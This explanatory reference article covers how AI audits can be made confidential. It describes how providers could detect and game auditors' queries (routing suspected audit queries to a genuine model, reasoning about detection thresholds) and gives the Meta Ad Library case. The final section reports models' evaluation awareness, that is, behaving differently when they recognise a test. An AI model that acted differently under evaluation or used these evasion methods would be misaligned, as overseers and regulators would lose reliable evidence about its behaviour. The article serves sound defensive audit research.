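# Hiding an auditor's queries from the model provider

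## Query-based audits and what the provider sees

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination of whether the system meets a stated standard, which may come from a law, an industry code or the developer's own claims. Regulators, academic researchers, specialised evaluation bodies and customers all carry out audits, and some laws now require them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several examples. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools employers use in hiring, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines.

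In many audits, the auditor, who tests the system and reports on it, chooses a set of queries and sends them to the provider, which runs the system. The auditor then draws a conclusion from the answers. The provider normally receives the queries in readable form before it has to answer them, so a provider that wants to look better than it is can exploit this. Even a provider that doesn't want to may record the queries in its logs and later include them in its training data. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to run an audit without showing the queries to the provider.

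### Black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system, query it and analyse the outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), watch its internal activity and retrain it. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to being allowed to crash-test a car, and access to the weights to being allowed to inspect every component as well.

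Cen and Alur value black-box access more than Casper and colleagues do. Cen and Alur treat it as the minimum for a meaningful audit and see advantages in it, because it exposes no trade secrets, lets the auditor try situations that have not yet arisen, and allows the same test to work on systems with different internals. Casper and colleagues consider it too weak for rigorous work, because there are so many possible inputs that serious failures can escape any test set, and because outputs alone seldom reveal why a failure occurred. They also observe that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on inputs and outputs. Queries are still the auditor's basic tool, and an auditor with fuller access will usually send them too.

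### From a sample to everyone else

No auditor can try every input, so the result rests on a sample. Suppose a lender uses a model that answers yes or no to loan applications, and a regulator wants to know whether it approves men and women at similar rates. The quantity of interest is the demographic parity gap:

gap = (share of group 1 that the model approves) − (share of group 0 that the model approves)

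The regulator cares about this gap among all applicants but can compute it only on the applications it submits, the audit set S. The lender fails the audit if the gap on S is larger than a tolerance ε.

Cen and Alur show that a query-based audit is a statistical hypothesis test. In one version, the auditor presumes that the provider complies and rejects this only if the answers would be sufficiently unlikely from a compliant system. The auditor decides beforehand how often it is willing to wrongly accuse a compliant provider. A larger sample then makes it easier to catch a noncompliant one.

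All this assumes that S resembles the population and that the same system answers both. The auditor can address the first assumption by drawing S at random, but it cannot control which system answers. If the provider uses selective answering, giving audit queries answers that ordinary users would not get, the gap on S reflects only that special treatment. A larger sample does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the same gap more precise.

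Black-box audit results may not match how a system behaves in practice if the provider can place a filter, a second model or a list of exceptions between the auditor and the software. Cen and Alur write that human recruiters can misreport their preferences to an auditor, whereas the results of black-box AI audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That seems right for a fixed piece of software that receives every input by the same route. In their closing discussion, Cen and Alur in effect concede that the guarantee has limits, because they list the match between audit evidence and deployed behaviour as a topic for further work.

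Very little special treatment is needed. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate the least a dishonest provider must do to pass. Changing one answer alters the approval rate of one group only, and alters it by one divided by the number of queries from that group. The most effective place to cheat is therefore the smaller group. If the true gap on S is d, and the smaller group contributes n queries, the provider must change at least

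(|d| − ε) × n

answers, rounded up to a whole number. Take an audit set of 400 queries, 200 from each group. Each changed answer moves the gap by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changed answers hide an excess of 0.01. An unbalanced audit set makes things easier still: with only 40 queries from the smaller group, one changed answer there moves the gap by 0.025, and a single change would do. Closing the gap honestly is a different order of task. By the same arithmetic, a lender with a million applicants in each group would have to decide at least 10,000 applications differently to remove an excess of 0.01.

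Godinot and colleagues assume a provider that would rather falsify answers than pay for a better system. They show how little falsification would cost, but not how often providers attempt it. Evidence of what providers actually do is scarce, partly because auditors don't notice successful manipulation. The best-documented case of a company shaping what a regulator's queries would find comes from online advertising.

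### The Meta Ad Library

An investigation that Jeff Horwitz published on 31 December 2025, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, draws on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Since 2018 Meta has run the Ad Library, a public database in which anyone can search for ads on its platforms by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators, troubled by a flood of ads for fraudulent investments and fake celebrity endorsements, used it to check on the company. This was a small query-based audit, in which the regulators entered search terms and treated the results as representative of the platform. Meta described it in one internal document as a "simple test" of how well the company was dealing with scams.

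The test mattered to Meta because its staff feared that Japan would require the company to verify every advertiser's identity. They estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that Meta could lose up to another 4.8% of its revenue from advertisers it would have to turn away.

Staff first identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library most often searched to find fraudulent ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and Meta's platforms. They described the purpose as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, according to a memo, the searches had found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week and none in the last four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a legislator from the governing party, told a local news outlet that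 fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule, but the account does not prove that the cleaner search results were the reason.

The company then extended the method to other countries, and staff compiled a large list of keywords for each one to "mimic what regulators may search for". They also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which left out those that Meta had already blocked. Whenever a new search brought up an ad, Meta's systems ran their enforcement checks on that ad again, so a regulator's own search triggered new checks on the ads it returned.

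Meta denies that any of this was deceptive. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads from the library, because the company was removing them from its systems overall. He said that staff check the library regularly because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Meta also denied to Blaze Media that the documents show the deletions becoming part of a "global playbook" against regulation (*Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation*). The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has since repeated the playbook charge in a lawsuit against Meta (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*). The suit relies heavily on the Reuters reporting, so it adds little independent evidence.

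Stone's reply partly answers the charge of concealment. The deleted ads did stop reaching users, and Horwitz describes a wider enforcement drive in Japan at the same time, so some of the improvement probably extended beyond the ads that the searches found. But the claim that fewer scams in the library mean fewer scams on the platform relies on the same sampling inference, which holds only while the searches remain a fair sample. Suppose a platform has 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches would find 300 of them. Deleting those 300 gives a perfect test result but reduces the number of scams by only 3%. The real proportion in Japan is unknown because the account gives no figure for scam ads outside the searches.

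The clean-up was evidently not thorough everywhere. In April 2026, a director of the Consumer Federation of America told WIRED that anyone could still find dubious ads in the library with search terms such as "free phone", according to Știrile ProTV's *Meta, acuzată că promovează reclame dubioase și înșelătorii online*. His organization is a party to the lawsuit, but WIRED's own brief search also found questionable ads.

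Godinot and colleagues, who use the case to motivate their work, write that Meta monitored the keywords of Japanese regulators, but Reuters describes them as the keywords of the library's Japanese users in general. If Reuters is right, Meta's staff did not have to single out any official's searches. They could study what people searched for, assume that officials searched for much the same, and concentrate the repair on the searches the test was likely to include.

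The Ad Library is a database of advertisements, not an AI model, so the comparison is imperfect. When Meta deletes an ad, it disappears for everyone, whereas a model provider can change an answer for the auditor alone. However, a short list of keywords is much easier to anticipate than the questions an auditor might ask a chatbot. The Japanese clean-up would more closely resemble a developer retraining its model on the exact examples an auditor found. Casper and colleagues warn that such training can leave the underlying problem in place, and that developers who have information about a test can change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

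### A wrong result now, a spent test later

Queries that the provider can see may compromise both the current audit and later ones. During the audit, a provider that recognises the queries can distort the result, so the auditor certifies a rate or a gap that users never experience. Afterwards, the provider still has the queries and can fix only those cases, or the queries can end up in its next model's training data. If the auditor asks the same questions a year later, a good score may reflect only familiarity with them.

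The later harm can occur even when a developer acts in good faith. If it fixes every failure an auditor reports, as most people would want, the old test will still exaggerate how much the system has improved. Cen and Alur note briefly that reusing data across audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees. Those guarantees assume that nobody shaped the system with the sample in mind, which is no longer true once a provider has worked through the sample. Yet auditors have good reasons to reuse questions, since careful ones are expensive to write and only a stable set allows comparison from year to year.

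The two harms call for different protection. The provider can distort a result only if it knows or guesses which queries matter by the time it answers, but it needs only its records to spoil a future test. An auditor who poses as an ordinary customer may get honest answers in March, then publish a report in June with a few examples that let the provider find the account in its logs. In Japan the two harms occurred together, because Meta's staff used a list drawn from past searches to clean up the results of later ones.

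### Readable, recognisable, deployed

Anyone deciding how far to trust a query-based audit can ask whether the provider can read the queries, whether it can tell that an audit is happening, and whether the answers come from the system that users get. A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

A provider that cannot read a query cannot fix the particular case it tests or keep its text for training. But the provider may still know that the query comes from an auditor. If only auditors encrypt their queries, for example, the provider can identify those queries by their encryption and route them all to a more cautious model. Queries can also be partly hidden, as when a provider sees a long list of questions but doesn't know which ones will count.

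When an auditor sends ordinary-looking questions from an ordinary account, the provider can read every word, so the auditor relies on it having no reason to single the questions out. Many official audits lack this protection. According to Godinot and colleagues, audits in regulatory settings are typically declared or easy to detect.

Even with either kind of secrecy, an auditor can measure the wrong thing. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm under study changed without notice, and cases where the data platforms shared with researchers did not match what users saw. A provider might likewise, through neglect, connect auditors to an older version of its model or to one with different filters. The audit would then describe a system that only auditors use, even though the answers were honest and the queries may have been private.

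## How audit queries give themselves away

A provider can often infer from the queries it receives that an audit is under way. A query may match a published test, or a series of queries may arrive in a pattern that customers rarely produce. Some of these clues are conclusive. Others only make an audit more likely, but that is often enough for a provider that wants to treat auditors differently.

### Giveaways in the text

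Audit queries are easiest to recognize when they come from a public benchmark, a published set of test questions with known answers. One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Anyone can download these benchmarks, so a provider can compare incoming queries with its own copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider could also look for queries that resemble a benchmark question without matching it word for word. Light rewording therefore gives limited protection.

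Auditors sometimes try to identify a model by asking it, "What model are you?" There are only so many ways to ask this, so a provider can prepare for all of them. The provider may not even need to detect the question. Cai and colleagues gave three models not made by Meta a standing instruction to present themselves as Meta's Llama. This sharply reduced the accuracy of identification, although some of the models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

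An auditor testing whether a lender's model treats women differently may send two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Real applicants almost never have exactly the same income, debts and employment history, so the matched pair stands out once the provider compares applications. A provider that notices the second application can repeat the decision it gave on the first. The pair then shows no discrimination, even if the model discriminates against real applicants.

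Other tests check a model's identity by giving it arbitrary passages that no customer would send and comparing its continuations with those of a trusted copy. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues used 25 random strings from Wikipedia in several languages and asked for continuations of at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that a dishonest provider could detect specially constructed queries like these and handle them separately.

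### The genuine model for the auditor only

Cai and colleagues study a commercial form of selective answering, in which a provider advertises and charges for one model but secretly runs a cheaper one. The substitute may be a smaller model or a quantized copy of the advertised one, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. In the scenario they call benchmark evasion, the provider checks each query for signs of a test, sends suspected audit queries to the advertised model and sends all other traffic to the substitute. The auditor receives authentic answers and wrongly concludes that the service is as advertised.

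The provider can also mix the two models at random. If it sends a share p of queries to the genuine model, the answers that a user sees follow the distribution

p × (genuine model's answers) + (1 − p) × (substitute's answers)

Cai and colleagues note that a sophisticated provider might raise p whenever the queries begin to look like an audit.

Such a provider does not need an accurate detector. Suppose it receives a million queries, 400 of them from an auditor, and its detector flags 95% of the audit queries and 2% of the rest. It flags 380 audit queries and about 20,000 ordinary ones, so fewer than one flagged query in 50 comes from the auditor. The detector still works well for passing audits, because nearly all the audit answers are genuine. Each false alarm costs the provider only the price of serving one customer properly, and it still saves money on the other 98% of its ordinary traffic.

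The detector doesn't have to catch every audit query. Cai and colleagues used a statistical test called model equality testing, which checks whether two collections of outputs could have come from the same model, on large Llama models with some answers swapped for those of quantized copies. When the copies supplied a fifth of the answers, the test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, the same as its preset false positive rate. At that rate, a provider that recognised four out of five audit queries could answer those with the original model, use the quantized copy for everything else, and expect to pass. With a larger sample or a more sensitive test, the provider would have to recognise a larger share of the audit queries.

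A check that relies only on answers will fail if the provider recognises all of its queries, because the provider will then answer them with the advertised model. Methods differ in how recognisable their queries are and in what they miss even when the provider doesn't recognise them. The comparison below draws on Cai and colleagues' results and Zhu and colleagues' assessment.

| Method | How recognisable the queries are | Weakness even if the provider does not recognise them |
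|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its identity | Very: there are few ways to ask | Does not reliably reveal size or quantization |
| Benchmark scores | Very: the questions are public | Quantized copies score almost the same |
| Model equality testing | Fairly: unusual and repeated prompts | Random mixing hides the substitute |
| Classifying the style of the text | Less: ordinary prompts will do | Needs many queries and misses quantized copies |
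| Comparing token probabilities | Depends on the prompts chosen | Needs a trusted copy and the provider's cooperation |

A classifier trained to tell models apart by their writing can separate unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, according to earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite. When they used similar classifiers to separate four models from their own quantized copies, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, which is about chance. The MMLU scores of one 70-billion-parameter Llama model and its quantized copy were also close, at 78.2% and 77.8%.

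Token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each next word was, give a stronger signal because they are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But the provider decides whether to publish them, and it could return the genuine model's probabilities for queries it suspects are part of an audit.

Cai and colleagues show what a dishonest provider could do, but they did not catch one doing it. There is better evidence that providers substitute one model for another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined shadow APIs, unofficial services that offer access to well-known models, and found widespread substitution among those it audited. This is evidence that services deceive customers in general, and they evidently did not hide it well from that audit, since the tests exposed it. A service that successfully singled out auditors would have looked honest, so we cannot learn from the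 study how common that is.

### Repetition, order and volume

A set of queries can stand out even if each one looks ordinary. Statistical tests often require asking the same question many times, because a language model can answer differently each time and the auditor wants to estimate the distribution of answers.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example, a test for relays, which are companies that pass customers' queries on to models run by others. The auditor asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the auditor can use the frequencies as a fingerprint and compare it with that of a trusted copy. The auditor sends each of five fixed prompts 50 times. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, an audit of this size was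 correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

The repetition that makes this test cheap also makes it easy to recognise. The paper prints all five prompts, and few customers ask a model to pick a colour 50 times. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a relay may inspect prompts, identify likely audit queries and route them to the advertised model. Their method of combining the five results offers some protection if the relay overlooks at least one informative prompt, because strong evidence from that prompt can outweigh reassuring results from the others. However, an operator who has read the paper would presumably look for all five.

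Zhu and colleagues avoid this by sending each prompt only once and using questions that resemble those of real users. To make up for not repeating prompts, their auditor samples many answers from its own trusted copy of the model. An auditor testing a company's private model for bias usually couldn't do this, because it would have no copy to sample.

The order of queries can also give an audit away. An auditor might reword every question in a benchmark but send them in the published order, so that the sequence of topics is still recognisable. Unusual volume or timing can reveal an audit too. If a mortgage broker who normally submits ten applications a week sends 400 in one afternoon, the lender has reason to look more closely, even if every application is plausible.

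### Linking separate accounts

An auditor could spread its queries over many accounts so that no single account stands out. The best public evidence on whether providers can detect this comes from their efforts to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation is common and legitimate, but the large AI companies forbid competitors from using it on their models.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked accounts by their shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical traffic patterns. It attributed each campaign to a company using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. It says it traced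 some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running.

The people behind these accounts were trying to avoid detection. Many of them reached Claude through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic says that both such mixing and Moonshot's use of several account types made detection harder.

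Other providers make similar claims. OpenAI told a US congressional committee in a memo that it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways to reach its models through third-party routers that disguised where the traffic came from (Seetharaman and Arámburo, Reuters). Google identified more than 100,000 prompts as a single campaign to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models.

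These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't easily check them. None of the three labs Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The reports also describe only the campaigns the companies noticed. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading American companies monitor for misuse in several layers, "with mixed success".

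Scale is another reason for caution in applying these cases to audits. The smallest of the three campaigns Anthropic described involved more than 150,000 exchanges, at least 375 times as many as an audit of 400 queries. Anthropic says that a typical prompt from a campaign may look harmless alone, and that the pattern becomes clear when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times. A small audit spread over a few unconnected accounts would leave much less evidence. But an auditor that pays for all its accounts with one institutional card creates the sort of link between them that Anthropic describes, however few queries it sends.

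These reports show that detection can change the answers, though none describes a provider using its detection tools against an auditor. Google says it recognised the Gemini campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. Android Authority describes this as adjusting the protections around that reasoning. Anthropic is developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers.

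An auditor could set off such defences by accident, because systematic audits also involve many similar prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities. Google attributes most of the extraction attempts it has seen to private companies and researchers, according to Android Authority. If an automated defence mistook an audit for distillation, the auditor might receive altered answers even though the provider did not intend to deceive anyone. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud services, so a mistake at one provider might also affect the auditor's work at another.

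### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encrypting a connection hides the words from anyone along the route, such as an internet company or the operator of a public Wi-Fi network. The observer can still see how much data passes and when. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model produces it, and the standard encryption adds only a small fixed amount to each piece:

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + constant

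The observer can therefore follow the sequence of sizes and the pauses between them.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested in *Whisper Leak* whether this is enough to identify a conversation's topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with about 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the encrypted answers. They then tested the classifiers on 20 versions held back from training, to check that the classifiers had not just learned particular wordings.

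For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations and penalises false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50%. The lowest score was 71%, for a small Amazon model.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimate how the method would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For the same 17 models, they project that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They recommend a conservative reading, and this projection deserves more caution than the basic result. If even one in 50,000 background conversations triggered a false alarm, half of the alarms would be wrong, and a sample of about 11,700 background questions is too small to rule out a rate that low.

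OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have since deployed countermeasures, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side-channel on encrypted LLM traffic*. One adds random amounts of filler to each piece of the answer. In McDonald and Bar Or's test, this lowered the classifier's score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. They think this probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, although none of the three defences they tried eliminated the leak completely.

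Traffic can reveal more than topics. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which an observer could estimate the total length of an answer from how long it took, and use that length to infer which category a model had assigned to an input. In an audit of a model that sorts people into categories, those assignments are the results the auditor is collecting.

The observer in these experiments is a third party on the network, not the provider, which can already read ordinary queries. For most audits, the leak therefore matters mainly because a third party might learn the subject of an investigation and pass it on. The leak matters more if the auditor hides its text from the provider, because a provider that carries encrypted queries to and from protected hardware still handles the traffic and could in principle study the sizes and timings.

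### Announced audits and research accounts

The circumstances of an audit often identify the auditor to the provider. Where the law requires a yearly audit, as New York City's does for automated hiring tools, the company knows that one is coming. A regulator may also have to give formal notice before it begins an audit. Even if the notice doesn't mention any queries, the provider learns from it when to watch for unusual traffic and perhaps which product to watch.

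A provider can also recognise researchers' queries if it gives researchers separate accounts or a separate interface. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes because people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited them. Such checks are reasonable, but they also require honest researchers to identify themselves before using these programmes.

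A provider may know that it is being audited without knowing which of its answers the auditor will use. Godinot and colleagues show that such a provider must falsify many more answers, so hiding the selection can still make cheating harder. But a notice that names the harms under investigation gives the provider information it can act on before any query arrives.

### When the provider knows the plan

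Suppose a regulator announces that it will examine a hiring system's error rates for women and for older applicants, but not for disabled applicants. The developer can then concentrate its repairs on the first two groups without seeing a query, falsifying an answer or treating the auditor differently from anyone else. Users get the same system that was audited, and the audit correctly measures the improvement for those two groups. The Meta Ad Library case involved a similar shift of effort towards what regulators were likely to check, although Meta's staff worked from actual search terms.

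*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models auditing as a two-step game. The auditor commits to a plan that the developer can see, and the developer then decides how much effort to spend on reducing each harm. The audit publishes statistics about every harm, but the statistics are more accurate for some harms than for others, and some harms receive more follow-up. The accuracy varies because the audit uses differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to published statistics. The noise protects the people in the data but does not hide the auditor's queries.

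In their model, each harm j has an observability score:

η = (share of follow-up it receives) × (how informative its statistic is)

In the worked example, every harm starts at size 1, and effort m reduces it to e^(−m), so that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Effort costs m²/2. The developer chooses its efforts to minimise

the sum over all harms of η × e^(−m) + m²/2

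The developer cares about a harm only to the extent that the audit exposes it. A harm with a low score therefore gets little attention, however serious it is.

The example has three harms, A, B and C, and the auditor regards A as three times as important as either B or C. Burnat and Davidson compare a plan that treats the harms equally with one that gives A most of the follow-up and the most accurate statistic. The figures below come from their calculation, except the two unweighted totals in the last row, which are simple sums.

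| | Equal attention | Attention concentrated on A |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on A | 0.177 | 0.375 |
| Effort on B and on C | 0.177 each | 0.049 each |
| Harm remaining in A | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Harm remaining in B and in C | 0.838 each | 0.952 each |
| Total harm, with A counted three times | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Total harm, unweighted | 2.51 | 2.59 |

When the auditor concentrates on A, the developer roughly doubles its effort there and nearly abandons B and C. The weighted total improves because A matters most to this auditor, though the unweighted total gets slightly worse. This result depends heavily on the auditor watching the right harm. If the auditor had concentrated on B instead, the developer would have neglected A and the weighted total would have risen to about 4.50, worse than under equal attention.

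An announced plan can therefore do good or harm. Burnat and Davidson's proof that the developer's response makes matters worse covers only a restricted case. In that case, two harms start out equal, the developer uses up a fixed budget, and the audit observes one harm better than the other. Their measure of damage gives more weight to harm that the audit observes poorly, and the proof requires the less visible harm to carry at least as much of this weight as the other. The developer then shifts effort from the less visible harm to the more visible one. Since extra effort on the same harm achieves less and uses more of the budget, the less visible harm grows by more than the other shrinks.

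Burnat and Davidson construct a case in which dividing attention in proportion to the size of each harm is not the best plan, because the developer's response also matters. They propose a method that takes this response into account. Compared with equal attention, the method lowered their measure of damage in preliminary simulations by 5 to 14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20 to 44% when some mattered more.

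All of this assumes a model in which the developer knows the plan and responds to it perfectly. Burnat and Davidson say nobody has yet tested whether real developers behave this way. Some pressure to do so seems likely, since a company has an obvious reason to put its engineers' limited time where a regulator will look. How far developers would go is much less clear, because they also answer to customers and courts, and may care about harms that no auditor measures. The plan is also always public in the model, so the results can't show whether a secret plan would leave users better off than a well-chosen public one.

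## Deciding what must be hidden, and from whom

An auditor may want to keep the provider from reading the queries, from telling which questions on a known list will count, or from noticing the audit at all. Which of these an audit needs depends on who might misuse the information and how long it stays useful to them.

### Four properties

Cryptographers define secrecy through guessing games, and the same approach works for audits. Each game starts with a fair coin toss that the provider cannot see. The auditor does one of two things depending on the result, and the provider guesses which, using everything it can observe. A provider that learns nothing is right half the time. Its advantage over chance is

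advantage = 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1

This measure is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. Protection is good if no provider with realistic computing power can score noticeably above 0.

Content privacy means that the provider cannot read the audit queries. To test for it, the provider names two queries of equal length, the auditor sends one of them in protected form, and the provider tries to tell which one was sent. Because the provider picks the queries, a method fails if it hides the exact words but reveals, for instance, whether a query is about chemistry.

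Selection privacy applies when the auditor and the provider both know a candidate set C, and the auditor secretly draws a smaller audit set S from it. The provider may read everything in C but must not learn which items are in S. In the corresponding game, the provider names two possible audit sets of the same size, and the auditor runs the audit with one of them.

Audit indistinguishability means that the provider cannot tell audit queries from ordinary use better than chance. Here the coin decides whether the provider receives a query from the auditor or from an ordinary user. If the provider flags a share t of audit queries and a share f of ordinary ones, it guesses correctly with probability (t + 1 − f) / 2, so its advantage is t − f.

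A fair version of this last game covers an account's whole history, because weak clues add up. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by modelling a dishonest provider whose choice of model may depend on both the current prompt and past interactions. Suppose a detector flags 3% of an auditor's queries and 2% of everyone else's, an advantage of only 0.01. If the flags are independent, an auditor's account with 400 queries will have ten or more flags about 76% of the time, and a customer's account of the same size about 28% of the time. A provider that singles out accounts with at least ten flags therefore has an advantage of nearly 0.5.

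OpenAI has in effect run a version of this game. To estimate how its GPT-6 Astra model would behave in use, it had Astra continue past coding tasks from OpenAI staff while another language model imitated the software tools. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared each simulated continuation with the original and tried to pick the real one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Sol picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, so it was right 57.4% of the time, an advantage of about 0.15. That is fairly close to chance, though a detector built for the purpose might do better than a general model following a prompt.

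Binding to the deployed system assures that the audited answers come from the system that users get. For any input, the answers should follow the same distribution whoever sends it. Because this property concerns sameness rather than secrecy, it involves no guessing game. The system includes the filters, standing instructions and choice of version that come between a user and the model.

### Having one property without another

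*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that had content privacy but not audit indistinguishability. An outside evaluator tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts. To keep the prompts from Google, the test ran inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. But Google knew an audit was under way because it had agreed to the evaluation and supplied the model. The enclave alone also could not show that Google's customers were using the same model.

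When an auditor poses as a customer, the queries may blend in with those of other customers, but the provider can still read them all. Blending in doesn't guarantee binding either, because the auditor might use the interface for programmers while the public uses a phone app with different filters.

The protocol of Godinot and colleagues offers selection privacy but not content privacy or indistinguishability. The provider knows it is being audited and reads and answers every item in C, but it doesn't learn which answers the auditor retrieves. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the provider can still alter its answers across all of C to pass the audit, so the protocol doesn't ensure binding.

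Content privacy comes closest to implying another property. If the auditor pads every query to the same length, content privacy also implies selection privacy, meaning the provider cannot tell which item of C a query is. Padding is needed because encryption usually hides a query's words but not its length. The content game uses two queries of equal length for the same reason. If both sides know C and its items differ in length, the provider can match the size of an unpadded encrypted query to an item.

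Binding does not require secrecy. Godinot and colleagues cite an earlier cryptographic protocol that certifies a system's fairness on the data it received during deployment. The certificate covers real use, even though the provider can read the data and knows about the check.

### What recognition costs the audit

An auditor can rarely reduce the provider's advantage to zero, so it helps to know how much harm a given advantage does. The calculation below is this reference's own, not a published result.

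Let r be the rate of violations under the provider's normal treatment. Let c be the lower rate when the provider flags a query and gives it clean treatment, for example by sending it to a more cautious model. Assume that flagging is independent of the outcome, so that the detector doesn't favour queries that are especially likely or unlikely to cause a violation. The audit then measures

(1 − t) × r + t × c

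while ordinary users experience

(1 − f) × r + f × c

The audit's figure is therefore too low by

(t − f) × (r − c)

This is the provider's advantage in the indistinguishability game, multiplied by the difference between the two treatments.

Suppose a chatbot gives prohibited advice in response to 30% of risky requests normally and 2% when the provider flags them, and the provider never flags ordinary users (f = 0). If it recognises 90% of the audit queries, the audit reads

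0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%

A regulator with a 5% limit would expect to pass this system, although its users encounter six times the permitted rate. The expected reading falls below the limit once t, the share of queries the provider recognises, exceeds 25/28, or about 0.89. If the provider recognises only half the queries, the expected reading is 16% and the system clearly fails.

With a finite sample, the provider also needs luck or a better detector. In an audit of 400 queries, t = 0.9 gives it just over a 60% chance of passing, because 4.8% is so close to the limit. To pass 95% of the time, it must recognise about 94% of the queries.

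If t equals f, the bias is zero, however large both are. A provider that gives clean treatment to 90% of everyone's risky requests really has reduced the rate to 4.8% for its users.

The value of f should come from users who make similar requests. A safety filter that catches dangerous questions from everyone will flag a larger share of a safety audit's queries than of ordinary traffic. That doesn't bias the audit if customers who ask the same questions get the same treatment.

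The independence assumption may make the audit look more reliable than it is. A detector that is best at spotting provocative prompts will tend to flag the queries most likely to cause violations, so the provider needs fewer flags to lower the measured rate. In the extreme case, it flags exactly the 30% of audit queries that would otherwise cause violations. If clean treatment works on all of them, the measured rate falls to zero with t at only 0.3.

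### Staff, hosts and training runs

An auditor may need to hide queries from a cloud host as well as from the provider's staff. The host can in principle read whatever its machines process, and it may have commercial ties to the provider. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects data unless the host and the chip's manufacturer collude, so the auditor has to consider both companies' interests. The Gemini pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the host and the provider were the same company.

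Queries can also end up in a later training run even if no one at the provider reads them. Trask and colleagues note that contracts and promises not to log queries have long kept outside tests confidential, but they rely on trust and may not prevent accidental leaks. They cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of the 31 models it tested. The study looked at published benchmarks, so it shows how easily test material spreads but doesn't measure how often private queries leak.

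### The model itself

None of these precautions hides a query from the model, which must process the input to answer it. An enclave can keep a prompt from Google's staff, but it must still pass the prompt to Gemini. If the prompt reads like a test, the model may recognise it as one, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may then behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. The bias formula still applies, even if nobody at the provider intends any deception. Here t is the share of audit queries that the model takes for tests and treats differently, and f is the same share for ordinary queries.

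In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often a model took covert actions (recounted in Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*).

A year later, such reasoning is common in some tests. Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour but, given these figures and the short testing period, did not consider them substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

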